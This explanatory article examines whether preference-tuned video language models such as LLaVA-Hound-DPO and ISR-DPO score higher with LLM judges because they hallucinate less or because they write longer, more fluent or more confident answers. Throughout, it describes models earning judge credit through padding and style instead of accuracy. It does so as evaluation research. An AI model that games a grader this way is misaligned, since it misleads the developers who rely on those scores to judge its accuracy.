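# Do preference-tuned video models earn higher judge scores through answer length and style or through fewer false claims?

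## How video models are preference-tuned and how a language model grades them

A video language model takes a video and answers a question about it in writing. These models sometimes make claims that the video doesn't support, called hallucinations, such as describing a dog that never appears or putting two events in the wrong order. A common remedy is preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then use another language model, the judge, to grade answers from before and after the tuning. The grades usually go up. Developers tend to attribute the rise to better grounding, meaning that the video supports more of what the model writes, but the grades could also rise because the tuned model writes longer, smoother or more self-assured answers.

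### One question through the pipeline

An invented twenty-second clip shows a woman chopping an onion, tipping it into a frying pan and stirring it. A cat jumps onto the counter and she lifts it down. The question is "What happens after the woman chops the onion?"

The model being preference-tuned has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to imitate given answers. *Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the recipe that many developers still follow, which is SFT on question-answer pairs, then optionally preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning therefore usually use the SFT model as the baseline.

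Preference tuning needs pairs of answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) built these pairs for a model named LLaVA-Hound-DPO. Their SFT model answered each of 20,000 questions six times, at a sampling setting that makes the answers vary. ChatGPT graded every answer from 1 to 5, reading a detailed caption in place of the video. For each question, the researchers randomly chose one answer graded 3 or higher as the preferred answer and one graded below 3 as the rejected answer. They dropped any question whose six answers were all graded 3 or higher or all graded below 3, which left about 17,000 pairs. For the onion clip, a pair might consist of "She tips the onion into a pan, stirs it and lifts a cat off the counter" (preferred) and "She puts it in soup" (rejected).

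The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly. With the video added, the loss builds on one quantity for each answer $y$:

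$$h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{V},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid\mathcal{V},x)}$$

Training then minimises a comparison of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the video, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{V},x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, here the SFT model. The fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since tuning began, and $h(y)$ is its logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value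 between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1, and *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset for Multi-Shot Audio-Visual Video* (2026) uses the same value for a video captioner.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the fraction is 1 and $h$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. If training makes the preferred answer about 148 times ($e^5$) more likely and the rejected answer 148 times less likely, $h$ becomes 5 for the preferred answer and $-5$ for the rejected one. The number inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times[5-(-5)]=1$, and the loss falls to about 0.31. Each training step works to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this effect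 is stronger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The formula has no term for truth. The model conditions on the video, but the label alone determines which answer is treated as better. The formula also ignores the size of the difference in grades, so in the recipe above, a pair with grades 3 and 2 counts as much as a pair with grades 5 and 1. In the onion pair, the preferred answer is more accurate, but it is also three times as long and more detailed, and nothing in the loss identifies which of these properties earned the label. Over thousands of pairs, training strengthens whatever the preferred answers tend to have in common. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) accordingly states that DPO makes a model more faithful to the video only to the extent that the feedback distinguishes grounded answers from fluent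 but unsupported ones.

### What the judge has to go on

After tuning, developers put new questions to both models and have a judge grade the answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the judge's verdicts into scores, yes-or-no decisions, choices between two answers and multiple-choice selections. When the judge is checking for hallucination, the form of the verdict matters less than the evidence the judge receives.

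That evidence is often a short reference answer, stored as the correct answer to the question. In *Video-ChatGPT*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to grade answers to several public question sets and reported both accuracy and an average score. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) uses a judge prompt modelled on theirs. The judge replies yes or no to whether the answer is a "meaningful match" for the reference and adds a whole-number score from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as correct. Papers report the share of passing answers as accuracy, but pass rate is a safer name because the judge has not consulted the video. *Moment-Video* (2026) explicitly forbids the judge from answering the question afresh or using outside knowledge.

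The references in ActivityNet-QA, a widely used question set, average only 1.9 words, according to *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026). If the reference for the onion clip is "fries it", the judge can confirm the frying and little else. It would not check a claim about a second cook or a burning towel. Agreement with human graders does not solve this problem. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) tested a correct-or-incorrect judge against people, and both annotators found it wrong in only 2.2% of cases. But those annotators worked from the model's answer, the reference and the judge's verdict, so they confirmed that the judge compares texts well, but not that the answers it accepts match the video.

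Maaz and colleagues also introduced grades from 1 to 5 on five aspects of an answer. One of these grades, for "detail orientation", directly rewards completeness and specificity. A version of the prompt in *Open-ended Hierarchical Streaming Video Understanding with Vision Language Models* (2025) has the judge check whether the answer covers all the major points of the video. The judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, but not the video, so it cannot determine what those points are.

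A detailed caption gives the judge more to check an answer against. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote a caption from ten evenly spaced frames of each video. ChatGPT then used the caption and a reference answer to grade answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A clearer or more complete answer can therefore earn a higher grade even if it contains just as many false claims. Omissions and mistakes in the caption also affect the grading. If the cat appears and leaves between two sampled frames, the caption omits it, and an answer that correctly mentions the cat looks wrong. If the caption says "pot" instead of "pan", an answer with the same mistake looks right. The judge in *CineMME* (2026) is instructed to treat the caption as the absolute ground truth, so it is not allowed to question either error.

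Zhang and colleagues compared their caption-reading judge with GPT-4V, which looked at the video frames, on 490 videos with two answers each. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.47, and the judges preferred the same answer in more than 70% of pairs, excluding ties. This moderate agreement may be enough to rank models over many questions, but it is too weak to establish whether a particular statement is false.

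Other evaluations have the judge choose between two answers, with or without the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with people better in this format than when they give scores. However, a choice doesn't measure how good either answer is. A win counts the same whether the judge preferred an answer with two invented details to one with three or chose between two flawless answers on style. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026), weaker judges reversed roughly half of their verdicts when the two answers swapped positions. Evaluators therefore often hide the models' names and randomise the order, as in the paired comparisons of *Frames2LoRA* (2026).

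In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that judges with video input did better than text-only judges working from a detailed description. In practice, though, a judge with video input sees only sampled frames. Islam and Song tested an extreme case, with 128 frames drawn from about 100 hours of video and pairs of answers that differed only in visual details. The best judge chose correctly in 75.4% of pairs, while human annotators agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a smaller sample. The researchers then inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61% of them, the search had never found the right stretch of video. In another 15% it had, but no sampled frame showed the deciding moment. A judge of a twenty-second clip doesn't have to search for the right stretch, but it still can't check what happens between its frames, or any sound if it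 receives no audio.

Judges in use in 2026 include hosted commercial models, open-weight language models, vision-language models and small models trained specifically as judges. Shaar and colleagues use the commercial model gpt-5.6-luna, as do Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*. *CineMME* uses the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Some vision-language judges receive frames, while the one in *Frames2LoRA* receives only text. Kumar (2025), in *VideoLLM Benchmarks and Evaluation*, warns that different judges may score the same response differently, so a comparison of two models means little unless the same judge graded both.

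### Four ways a grade can rise

A tuned model can earn a higher grade than the SFT model by making fewer false statements about the video, which is the difference of interest here. It can also earn one by making more true statements, using more words for the same content, or phrasing the same content more fluently or confidently. These other differences are confounds, because they could also explain the difference in grades.

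Suppose the SFT model answered the onion question with "I think she puts the onion in a pan and adds garlic." This answer has twelve words and makes one true claim and one false one, since the clip contains no garlic. A judge that reads a caption but never sees the clip gives the answer a 2. Each answer below changes one thing about it. The clip and the grades are invented, but a text-only judge might well give these grades.

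| What changed | Tuned model's answer | Words | True | False | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements | "I think she puts the onion in a pan." | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| More true statements | "I think she puts the onion in a pan, adds garlic, stirs, and lifts a cat off the counter." | 19 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| More words, same content | "I think that what she does next, after chopping the onion, is that she puts the onion in a pan, and that she then adds garlic to the pan." | 29 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
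| More confident wording | "She definitely puts the onion in a pan and adds garlic." | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With a pass mark of 3, the SFT answer fails and the other four pass, so the pass rate on this question rises from 0 to 100% however the model changed its answer. Three of those four answers still include the garlic, and the answer with the largest gain in the table hallucinates exactly as much as the original. Researchers have measured how much real judges reward padding and confidence.

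More detailed verdicts can distinguish some of the routes. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses a text-only judge that first classifies a response as a definite answer, a hedged guess or a refusal, then assesses its content, so confidence and correctness are judged separately. Shaar and colleagues give their judge a list of claims for each question, and it marks each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted. Recall is the share of the required claims that the answer asserts. Precision is the number of asserted claims divided by the number asserted or contradicted. If the required claims for the onion clip are the pan, the stirring and the cat, the SFT answer has a recall of one third and the answer with more true statements has a recall of 1, while padding and confidence don't raise recall. But precision is 1 for all five answers, including the one that mentions garlic, because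 garlic doesn't contradict any listed claim. This kind of judge can therefore catch errors about listed facts but miss invented details that aren't on the list.

Length is the hardest of these differences to deal with, because part of its effect is legitimate. The models that Shaar and colleagues tested fell short mainly on recall, leaving out many of the claims that a complete answer needed. A longer answer that supplied those claims would be better in substance and not just in style, though it would not be evidence of less hallucination. An analyst who removes every part of the grade that varies with length, for instance by regression, would therefore remove the credit for true details such as the stirring and the cat along with the credit for padding. The adjustment can also raise a grade for the wrong reason. An answer that leaves out both the garlic and the cat is shorter, and a correction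 for length would reward both omissions, although only leaving out the garlic improves the answer.

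## Judge scores before and after tuning: the LLaVA-Hound-DPO results

Zhang and colleagues present LLaVA-Hound-DPO as the first successful use of DPO on a video language model, and it had a higher pass rate than the SFT model on every test they ran. Some later researchers took the result to be about hallucination. In *Oracle-RLAIF*, Shi, Glatt and colleagues (2025) credit the model with reducing hallucinations about time, and they list the paper in their bibliography under the wrong title, "Reducing hallucinations in video-LLMs via direct preference optimization".

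The SFT model and the tuned model share an architecture, Video-LLaVA, and the same earlier training, which included 900,000 video captions and 240,000 video questions with answers. The tuned model was then trained for three passes over the preference pairs, so whatever raised the pass rate came from that last stage. But neither the first version of the paper, from April 2024, nor the 2025 NAACL conference version reports the length of either model's answers, which is the most obvious confound.

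### The gain under three versions of the judge

The main results come from three public question sets, MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, in which the reference answer is a single word. GPT-3.5 graded the answers using Maaz and colleagues' prompt. The average pass rate rose from 62.65% to 70.75% after tuning. On a fourth set, NExT-QA, it rose from 60.60% to 74.27%.

Zhang and colleagues graded the same models with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took their headline figures from the June 2023 version because its scores came closest to those published for Video-LLaVA.

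| Judge version | SFT average | DPO average | Average gain | MSVD-QA gain | MSRVTT-QA gain | TGIF-QA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 74.83 | 82.03 | 7.20 | 2.85 | 8.25 | 10.50 |
| June 2023 | 62.65 | 70.75 | 8.10 | 5.03 | 11.42 | 7.87 |
| November 2023 | 67.76 | 77.61 | 9.85 | 4.96 | 12.62 | 11.97 |

Changing the judge moves the SFT model's average by about 12 points, more than tuning does. If the SFT model's score had come from a paper that used the March version and the tuned model's score from another that used the June version, tuning would have appeared to lower the score.

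This was a real risk at the time because, as Wu (2024) pointed out in *FreeVA*, researchers usually called the judge by the generic name "gpt-3.5-turbo", which OpenAI redirected to newer versions. Two teams could therefore run identical code and get different judges. Wu graded an image model that had never trained on video, and its pass rate on MSVD-QA was 82.4% with the March 2023 version, 71.8% with the June 2023 version and 74.4% with the January 2024 version. The January version passed more answers than the June version on MSVD-QA but fewer on ActivityNet-QA (51.6% against 54.5%), so neither was consistently stricter. Some later papers, such as *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024), name their judge's version for this reason.

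The instability seems to come from deciding what matches a very short reference. On the five-aspect grades that Maaz and colleagues introduced for longer text, Wu's model scored 2.88, 2.90 and 2.88 for correctness under the same three versions.

The DPO model scores higher than the SFT model under all three versions of the judge, as long as the same version grades both models. There is no clear sign that the gain depends on fitting one version's quirks. The March version labelled the training pairs, so a model that had learned its quirks should gain most under that version, but its average gain there is the smallest of the three. This could be partly because the March version already passed three quarters of the SFT model's answers, leaving less room for improvement. The DPO model reduces the failure rate by 29% under the March version, 22% under the June version and 31% under the November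 version.

These three judges are closely related, though, and may all give fuller answers higher scores. GPT-3.5 was also a poor judge of video answers. In *MMBench-Video* (2024), two of the researchers rated answers to 100 questions by hand. GPT-3.5's grades were further from theirs than GPT-4's were, and tended to be too high.

The yes-or-no prompt doesn't always make a judge lenient. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) used a prompt of this type with a newer, text-only judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. One of the researchers regraded 150 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and found that it had wrongly rejected more answers than it had wrongly accepted. Current judges also agree fairly well with each other on narrow decisions. Shaar and colleagues had three of them mark 27,875 claims as asserted, contradicted or omitted. Agreement between any two, measured by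 Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.71 and 0.78. Regrading the two LLaVA-Hound models with judges like these would be an easy way to check the 2024 figures.

### How a long answer passes against a one-word reference

Before language models were used as judges, evaluators often required an answer to match the reference exactly, which penalised long answers. *WorldQA* (2024) gives the example of "a cute teddy bear", which earns nothing if the reference is "a teddy bear". In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) studied 400 answers to questions about images that human raters had accepted but exact matching had mostly failed to credit. About 28% of these answers differed from the reference in how detailed or wordy they were.

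A language-model judge removes that penalty. Under the prompt in *Frames2LoRA*, the judge first extracts the part of the response that answers the question, then compares it with the reference. The response doesn't have to be concise, and a correct main answer with harmless extra detail earns 4 out of 5. The judge in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* also accepts an answer that is more specific than the reference, as long as the two don't contradict each other.

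These rules are sensible, and much of the credit they give is deserved. Mañas and colleagues found that their language-model judge tracked human ratings better than exact matching did. But few false claims contradict a one-word reference answer. Suppose the question about the onion clip is "What is the woman doing?" and the reference is "cook". The true answer "She is chopping an onion" might fail, while "She is chopping an onion, cooking it with garlic and chatting to a friend" would probably pass, although the clip contains neither garlic nor a friend.

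Some real references are even harder to guess. For a video about dyeing Easter eggs, Zhang and colleagues reproduce one MSRVTT-QA question about what some children are doing, with the reference "color", and another about what some girls and their mother are doing, with the reference "marble". A model that names several activities has more chances to hit the annotator's word. If each claim had an independent probability $p$ of matching and the judge ignored the misses, an answer with $n$ claims would pass with probability

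$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.4$, an answer with one claim would pass 40% of the time and an answer with three claims would pass 78% of the time. The true effect could be much smaller, because real claims aren't independent and judges sometimes penalise the claims that miss.

There is little available evidence on its size. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, a human checked the judge's decisions on the content of 95 responses. The judge had accepted five that the human rejected and rejected two that the human accepted. This suggests the judge leans slightly towards acceptance, but the sample covers answers of every length. *CHIRP* (2025) is more relevant, although it concerns images. In that study, researchers had models answer 100 questions both briefly and at length, then graded the answers by hand. For the larger models, long answers were not noticeably more accurate. The two kinds of answer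 tended to be right on different questions, so counting a question as correct when either answer was right gave a higher score.

The *CHIRP* result counts against the idea that long answers score higher simply because they contain more guesses. However, a human grader may reject a wrong addition that GPT-3.5 would accept. A direct test for video would pad a fixed set of answers and have a judge grade the original and padded versions against one-word references. There appears to be no published test like this, so how much length affects scores on MSVD-QA and similar sets remains unknown.

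### The long-answer test shares its judge with the training data

In the April 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues write that one-word reference answers make it harder to check for hallucination. They therefore built a second test from 2,000 videos in each of seven collections. GPT-4V captioned each video, and ChatGPT used the caption to write three questions with full-sentence reference answers. ChatGPT then graded the models' answers, and a 3 counted as a pass. On videos from ActivityNet, one of the seven collections, the pass rate rose from 66.62% to 76.62% after tuning.

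The longer references are an improvement, but the judge is the March version of GPT-3.5, which also labelled the training pairs, using the same prompt and captions made by the same method. Training taught the model to write answers that this judge grades 3 or higher, which is also what the test counts. The gain also appears in the four of seven collections that supplied no training videos, so the model learned something that carries over to new videos. The test doesn't show whether that was accuracy or a way of writing that this judge grades highly.

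Errors in the captions can also affect both training and testing. Human annotators checked 75 captions and found false items in 14 and missing items in 8. One caption describes a truck as approaching when it is driving away, and another omits a change of score in a hockey match. If GPT-4V makes the same kind of mistake in training and test captions, a model can earn credit for learning it. Zhang and colleagues recommend their test only for development and describe its numbers as indicative.

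The training labels are less reliable than the size of the gain might suggest. ChatGPT agreed only moderately with GPT-4V, which was given video frames, and the figure of more than 70% for shared preferences excludes ties. Across the 490 videos for which ChatGPT preferred one answer, GPT-4V preferred the same answer for 286 (58%), preferred the other for 107 (22%) and gave both the same grade for 97. GPT-4V was not necessarily right when they disagreed, since it had no reference answer.

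Random disagreement of this sort would mostly slow the training, but consistent disagreement would be worse. If ChatGPT tended to prefer the fuller answer whenever the caption didn't settle the facts, the model would learn from the pairs to write fuller answers. The lengths of the preferred and rejected answers would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report those either.

One of the paper's side experiments is evidence against the simplest stylistic explanation, that sounding more like ChatGPT is enough to raise judge scores. Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO with the ChatGPT-written reference as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. If that explanation were right, scores should have risen, but the average pass rate on the three collections that had supplied training videos fell from 66.06% to 62.76%. The result isn't decisive, because the SFT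 model had already learned to imitate such references and may have had little of their style left to pick up.

### What the average grades add

The long-answer test has one advantage over the public sets, which is that its pass rate and its mean score come from the same grade. The prompt asks ChatGPT for an integer from 1 to 5. For whole-number grades, the mean is

$$\text{mean}=1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5$$

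where $s_k$ is the share of answers graded $k$ or higher. Every answer gets 1 point to begin with and another for each grade it reaches, so an answer graded 4 counts once in $s_2$, once in $s_3$ and once in $s_4$. The pass rate is $s_3$. Subtracting the change in pass rate from the change in mean therefore gives the combined change in the other three shares.

| Video source | SFT pass rate | DPO pass rate | SFT mean | DPO mean | Change in $s_3$ | Change in $s_2+s_4+s_5$ |
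|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 66.62% | 76.62% | 3.05 | 3.18 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| VIDAL | 60.50% | 70.06% | 2.88 | 3.04 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| WebVid | 71.07% | 79.82% | 3.17 | 3.29 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| MSVD | 66.99% | 73.64% | 3.09 | 3.12 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| MSRVTT | 57.82% | 68.29% | 2.85 | 2.98 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| TGIF | 66.13% | 74.00% | 3.07 | 3.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| SSV2 | 35.07% | 48.89% | 2.23 | 2.53 | +0.14 | +0.16 |

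The means have only two decimal places, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.01, which isn't enough to change any of the signs.

On MSVD, about 67 more of every 1,000 answers passed after tuning. If each of those answers had moved from 2 to 3 and nothing else had changed, the total score per 1,000 answers would have risen by 67 points. It rose by only about 30, so the model lost some 37 points elsewhere. More answers must have dropped to 1, or fewer must have reached 4 or 5, or both. TGIF shows the same pattern. On the SSV2 collection, where the SFT model passed only 35% of the time, the mean instead rose by 0.30, more than twice what the change in pass rate alone would add.

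Padding could produce the MSVD pattern. Extra detail might lift an incomplete answer from 2 to 3 while an invented detail pulled a perfect answer down from 5 to 4. But this pattern alone doesn't implicate length, because other changes would produce it too. A model that became vaguer would make fewer bad mistakes and also give fewer excellent answers. The training recipe is another candidate. Any answer graded 3 or higher could serve as the preferred one, so the pairs rewarded crossing the pass mark and gave the model no reason to turn a 4 into a 5. (A diagram in the published paper describes the pairs differently, as the highest-graded answer against the lowest, which would have favoured top grades more.)

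This arithmetic doesn't work for the public one-word sets. There the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a separate score from 0 to 5, and the two needn't agree. *MovieChat* (2023) reports cases in which GPT-3.5 paired a yes with a 0 or a no with a 5. Rewriting the prompt didn't fix the problem, so the researchers screened the results by hand.

Grading each quality separately would be more informative than any calculation of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' prompt lists four qualities, but the judge gives only one score. *MMOU* (2026) also gives its judge, GPT-5, a reference and a detailed caption, but has it grade correctness, completeness, faithfulness and clarity separately. Correctness counts for half of the overall score and the other three for a sixth each. The separate grades need reporting alongside the overall score, because it can rise even when faithfulness falls. For example,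 an answer that gains a point each for completeness and clarity but loses one for faithfulness scores about 0.17 higher overall.

### Answer lengths and later judged results

The LLaVA-Hound paper shows answer length directly only in two printed examples, and the tuned model's answer is shorter in both. One question asks what moves a glass into a bowl, and the reference is "bird". The SFT model's 12-word answer says a person's hand does it. The tuned model's 11-word answer says a parrot does, which is clearly more accurate. The other question asks what a cartoon show is about, and the reference is "superhero". The SFT model's 23-word answer describes a character in a spacesuit and invents a speech bubble. The tuned model's 18-word answer leaves out the speech bubble and says the show appears to be about adventure and exploration. That answer contains less to object to, but it is vaguer and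 still misses the superhero.

Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate improvement, so they can't replace measuring length across thousands of answers. They do show that a better answer from this model needn't be longer. Length measurements are available for ISR-DPO, a later method that starts from the same data.

LLaVA (2024), the project behind the open-source LLaVA-NeXT-Video models, soon announced a "significant performance boost" from similar tuning, using DPO with AI feedback. The results in *Oracle-RLAIF* are less uniform. For DPO, Shi and colleagues had an existing SFT model write two answers to each question, and GPT-4o, which saw the same images, chose between them. They also tried their own reinforcement learning method, in which GPT-4o ranks five answers. GPT-3.5 judged the results on three public datasets. The last column shows results on Video-MME, a multiple-choice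 test that needs no judge.

| Model | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA | Video-MME (short and medium videos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.2% | 52.4% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| DPO | 64.7% | 53.2% | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| Ranking method | 73.5% | 60.8% | 48.0% | 43.2% |

DPO lowered the pass rate on two of the three judged sets, so preference tuning doesn't always raise judge scores. Shi and colleagues think that a model learns less from each DPO update than from each update with their ranking method, and that the DPO model would have overtaken the SFT model with more training. The training curve of LLaVA-Hound-DPO gives this some support. Halfway through its first pass over the preference pairs, that model scored below its SFT baseline on six of the seven long-answer sets, but by the end of the pass it scored higher on all seven.

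The same DPO model gained almost four points on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test where wording can't earn credit. The judged and multiple-choice tests use different videos and questions, so the contrast doesn't isolate the judge's effect, but it suggests that judged scores can miss an improvement as well as exaggerate one. Zhang and colleagues didn't make this comparison in the LLaVA-Hound paper and list the absence of multiple-choice tests among its limitations. Other researchers have since tested the model for hallucinations using fixed-format questions.

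Shi and colleagues don't report answer lengths either. They mention length only to explain why an earlier model, VLM-RLAIF, scored slightly lower than the SFT model on Video-MME (36.9% against 37.5%). Its developers trained it against a separate reward model, and Shi and colleagues suggest that such models respond to surface features like response length or particular keywords. They didn't test this.

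## Answer length tracked over repeated rounds of tuning

In *ISR-DPO* (iterative self-retrospective direct preference optimization), Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured answer length in a model derived directly from LLaVA-Hound-DPO. They tuned the model for several more rounds, let it choose its own preferred answers, and plotted how long the answers became. An earlier version of the paper, *i-SRT* (2024), describes the same method and prints more of the models' answers.

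### How the loop works

The first-round model is the LLaVA-Hound SFT model after DPO on Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs. It is in effect a remake of LLaVA-Hound-DPO, and on the seven long-answer test sets its pass rates come within about one point of that model's. Every later round then repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers each of about 17,000 video questions twice, at a sampling setting that makes the two answers differ.
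2. The same model, given the video, the question and both answers, picks the answer it considers "least wrong".
3. DPO trains the model on those picks, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

Each round uses the same videos and questions but new answers and labels. Ahn and colleagues include the first round in their count of nine, so the ninth-round model has been tuned on eight rounds of its own judgments.

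Training a model on its own verdicts is called self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues introduced it for text models in 2024 and ran it for a third as many rounds. Ahn and colleagues use plain self-rewarding as their baseline. In their own method, ISR-DPO, the judge also receives a description of the video, which the model writes itself and revises every round using the video and the previous version. The description is meant to make the judge choose the answer that fits the video, not just the one that reads well.

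The model whose answers are under review also writes the description, so the description isn't independent evidence. If the model mistakenly sees garlic in the onion clip, garlic can turn up in both the answer and the description. Revision can fix some mistakes. In one video of aquarium fish, the fish are identified as Betta fish in the first description and as goldfish in the fifth, which Ahn and colleagues treat as an improvement. The descriptions also get longer. The first one for this video has 22 words and the ninth has about 110, although the prompt asks for a concise description. The ninth ends with a remark that the focus stays on "the visual spectacle of the fish".

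Both arms had some encouragement to write long answers from the start, because the prompt that produces the answers describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The judge's prompt doesn't mention length.

### What happened to the answers' length

Under plain self-rewarding, the average answer grew steadily from round to round. Ahn and colleagues also compared the two arms on three measures, and the self-rewarding arm came out higher on each:

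- the length of the chosen answers in the preference pairs
- the ratio of the chosen answer's length to the rejected answer's length
- the length of the answers to test questions, on all seven test sets

The paper shows these results only in graphs, without numerical values, so it doesn't state how much longer the answers became.

The ratio is the most informative of the three because it measures how much the training pairs reward length. At a ratio of 1.1, the chosen answers are 10% longer than the rejected ones. Any ratio above 1 rewards longer answers, though a lower one does so more weakly. The lower ratio in Ahn and colleagues' own arm may therefore mean only that answers grew more slowly, although they take it as a sign that training shortened them.

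Even a small length imbalance in the preference data can make a model's answers much longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used two text datasets in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and a single run of ordinary DPO produced answers twice as long. Repeated rounds add to this because each starts from answers that the last round already lengthened. If every round made answers 10% longer, eight rounds would make them 2.1 times as long. The reference model in Ahn and colleagues' loss also carries a round number, which suggests that each round ties the model to a recent version of itself rather than to the original SFT model. In Yuan and colleagues' text experiments, output length rose to 2.5 times its starting value, according to *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024).

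The printed examples give some idea of the lengths involved. *i-SRT* shows ninth-round answers from both arms to four questions.

| Question | Reference answer | Self-rewarding model | ISR-DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the beach soccer teams wearing? | One team is in blue, the other in orange | 96 words; "lighter colors" and "darker hues", but neither blue nor orange | 63 words; blue and orange |
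| What chips are on the plate? | Triangular yellow tortilla chips in a circular pattern | 75 words; yellow corn chips, no triangles | 58 words; triangular golden-yellow tortilla chips |
| How heavy is the discus? | 1.5 kg | 92 words; 5 kg, 5.5 kg and 6 kg | 41 words; 1.5 kg |
| What protective gear is the person wearing? | A welding helmet and gloves | 94 words; both, plus a long-sleeved shirt and a face shield | 63 words; both |

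The self-rewarding answers average 89 words and the ISR-DPO answers 56. Ahn and colleagues chose these examples to show their method at its best, so the accuracy in the last column is weak evidence, but the lengths are still useful. The full-sentence reference answers here have fewer than 20 words, so even ISR-DPO's answers are several times as long as the question needs. The only published first-round answer has 21 words. It answers a different question, but it suggests that ISR-DPO's answers also grew, though less than the self-rewarding ones.

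### What "verbosity hallucination" covers

That 21-word answer is about a make-up video. The question is why the video suggests lip gloss instead of lipstick, and the reference answer quotes on-screen text saying lip gloss is easier to touch up. In the first round, the model answers that lip gloss is easier to apply and less messy. By the fifth round of self-rewarding, its answer has grown to about 91 words. It quotes the on-screen text, adds a second quotation about lip balm in a tube, and twice mentions how practical lip gloss is. The ninth-round answer, at about 107 words, keeps both quotations and adds that lip gloss suits "on-the-go touch-ups" and that the video seems to promote it as user-friendly.

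Ahn and colleagues call this an example of "verbosity hallucination", meaning content in an overlong answer that is irrelevant to the video or the question. The term is broader than the usual sense of hallucination because it includes true remarks that don't help answer the question. Most of the late additions in the lip-gloss example are of this kind, repeating or interpreting what the answer has already said.

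The example also does not fit a simple pattern of steady decline. Between the first round and the fifth, the answer grew longer and gained exactly the fact needed to match the reference, so a judge comparing the two texts would be right to raise the grade. From the fifth round to the ninth, the added length was almost all padding.

In another example, the models are asked what an athlete is doing, and the correct answer is the long jump. The self-rewarding model describes a sprint race in both the fifth and ninth rounds, in answers of about 80 and 97 words. One answer describes the athlete crossing a finish line, and the other describes the athlete dealing with officials and celebrating. The ISR-DPO answers, about 54 and 64 words long, both describe a run-up, a take-off and a landing in the sand pit, and one names the long jump.

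Here the longer answers contain more false claims, but length didn't cause the main error. The self-rewarding answers name the wrong event in their first sentence, and the four-word answer "The athlete is sprinting" would have made the same mistake. The extra sentences add details that fit a sprint.

### The wordier model still gained most of the points

If self-rewarding makes answers longer over repeated rounds by adding text not grounded in the video, we might expect judged scores to stall or fall. The paper's results are spread over three tables. Two give the first-round model's pass rates, and the third compares ways of supplying the description, with a row for a judge given no description.

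That row is almost certainly the ninth-round self-rewarding model. Ahn and colleagues define self-rewarding as ISR-DPO without the visual description. The full method's row matches the ninth-round ISR-DPO results exactly, and *i-SRT* states that evaluations use the ninth round unless noted otherwise.

| Test set | First-round model | Ninth round, self-rewarding | Gain | Ninth round, ISR-DPO | Further gain from the description |
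|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 75.58% | 81.96% | 6.38 | 82.99% | 1.03 |
| VIDAL | 70.07% | 76.71% | 6.64 | 79.00% | 2.29 |
| WebVid | 80.74% | 87.24% | 6.50 | 88.11% | 0.87 |
| MSVD | 74.33% | 78.73% | 4.40 | 80.36% | 1.63 |
| MSRVTT | 68.18% | 73.42% | 5.24 | 75.42% | 2.00 |
| TGIF | 73.57% | 77.10% | 3.53 | 78.58% | 1.48 |
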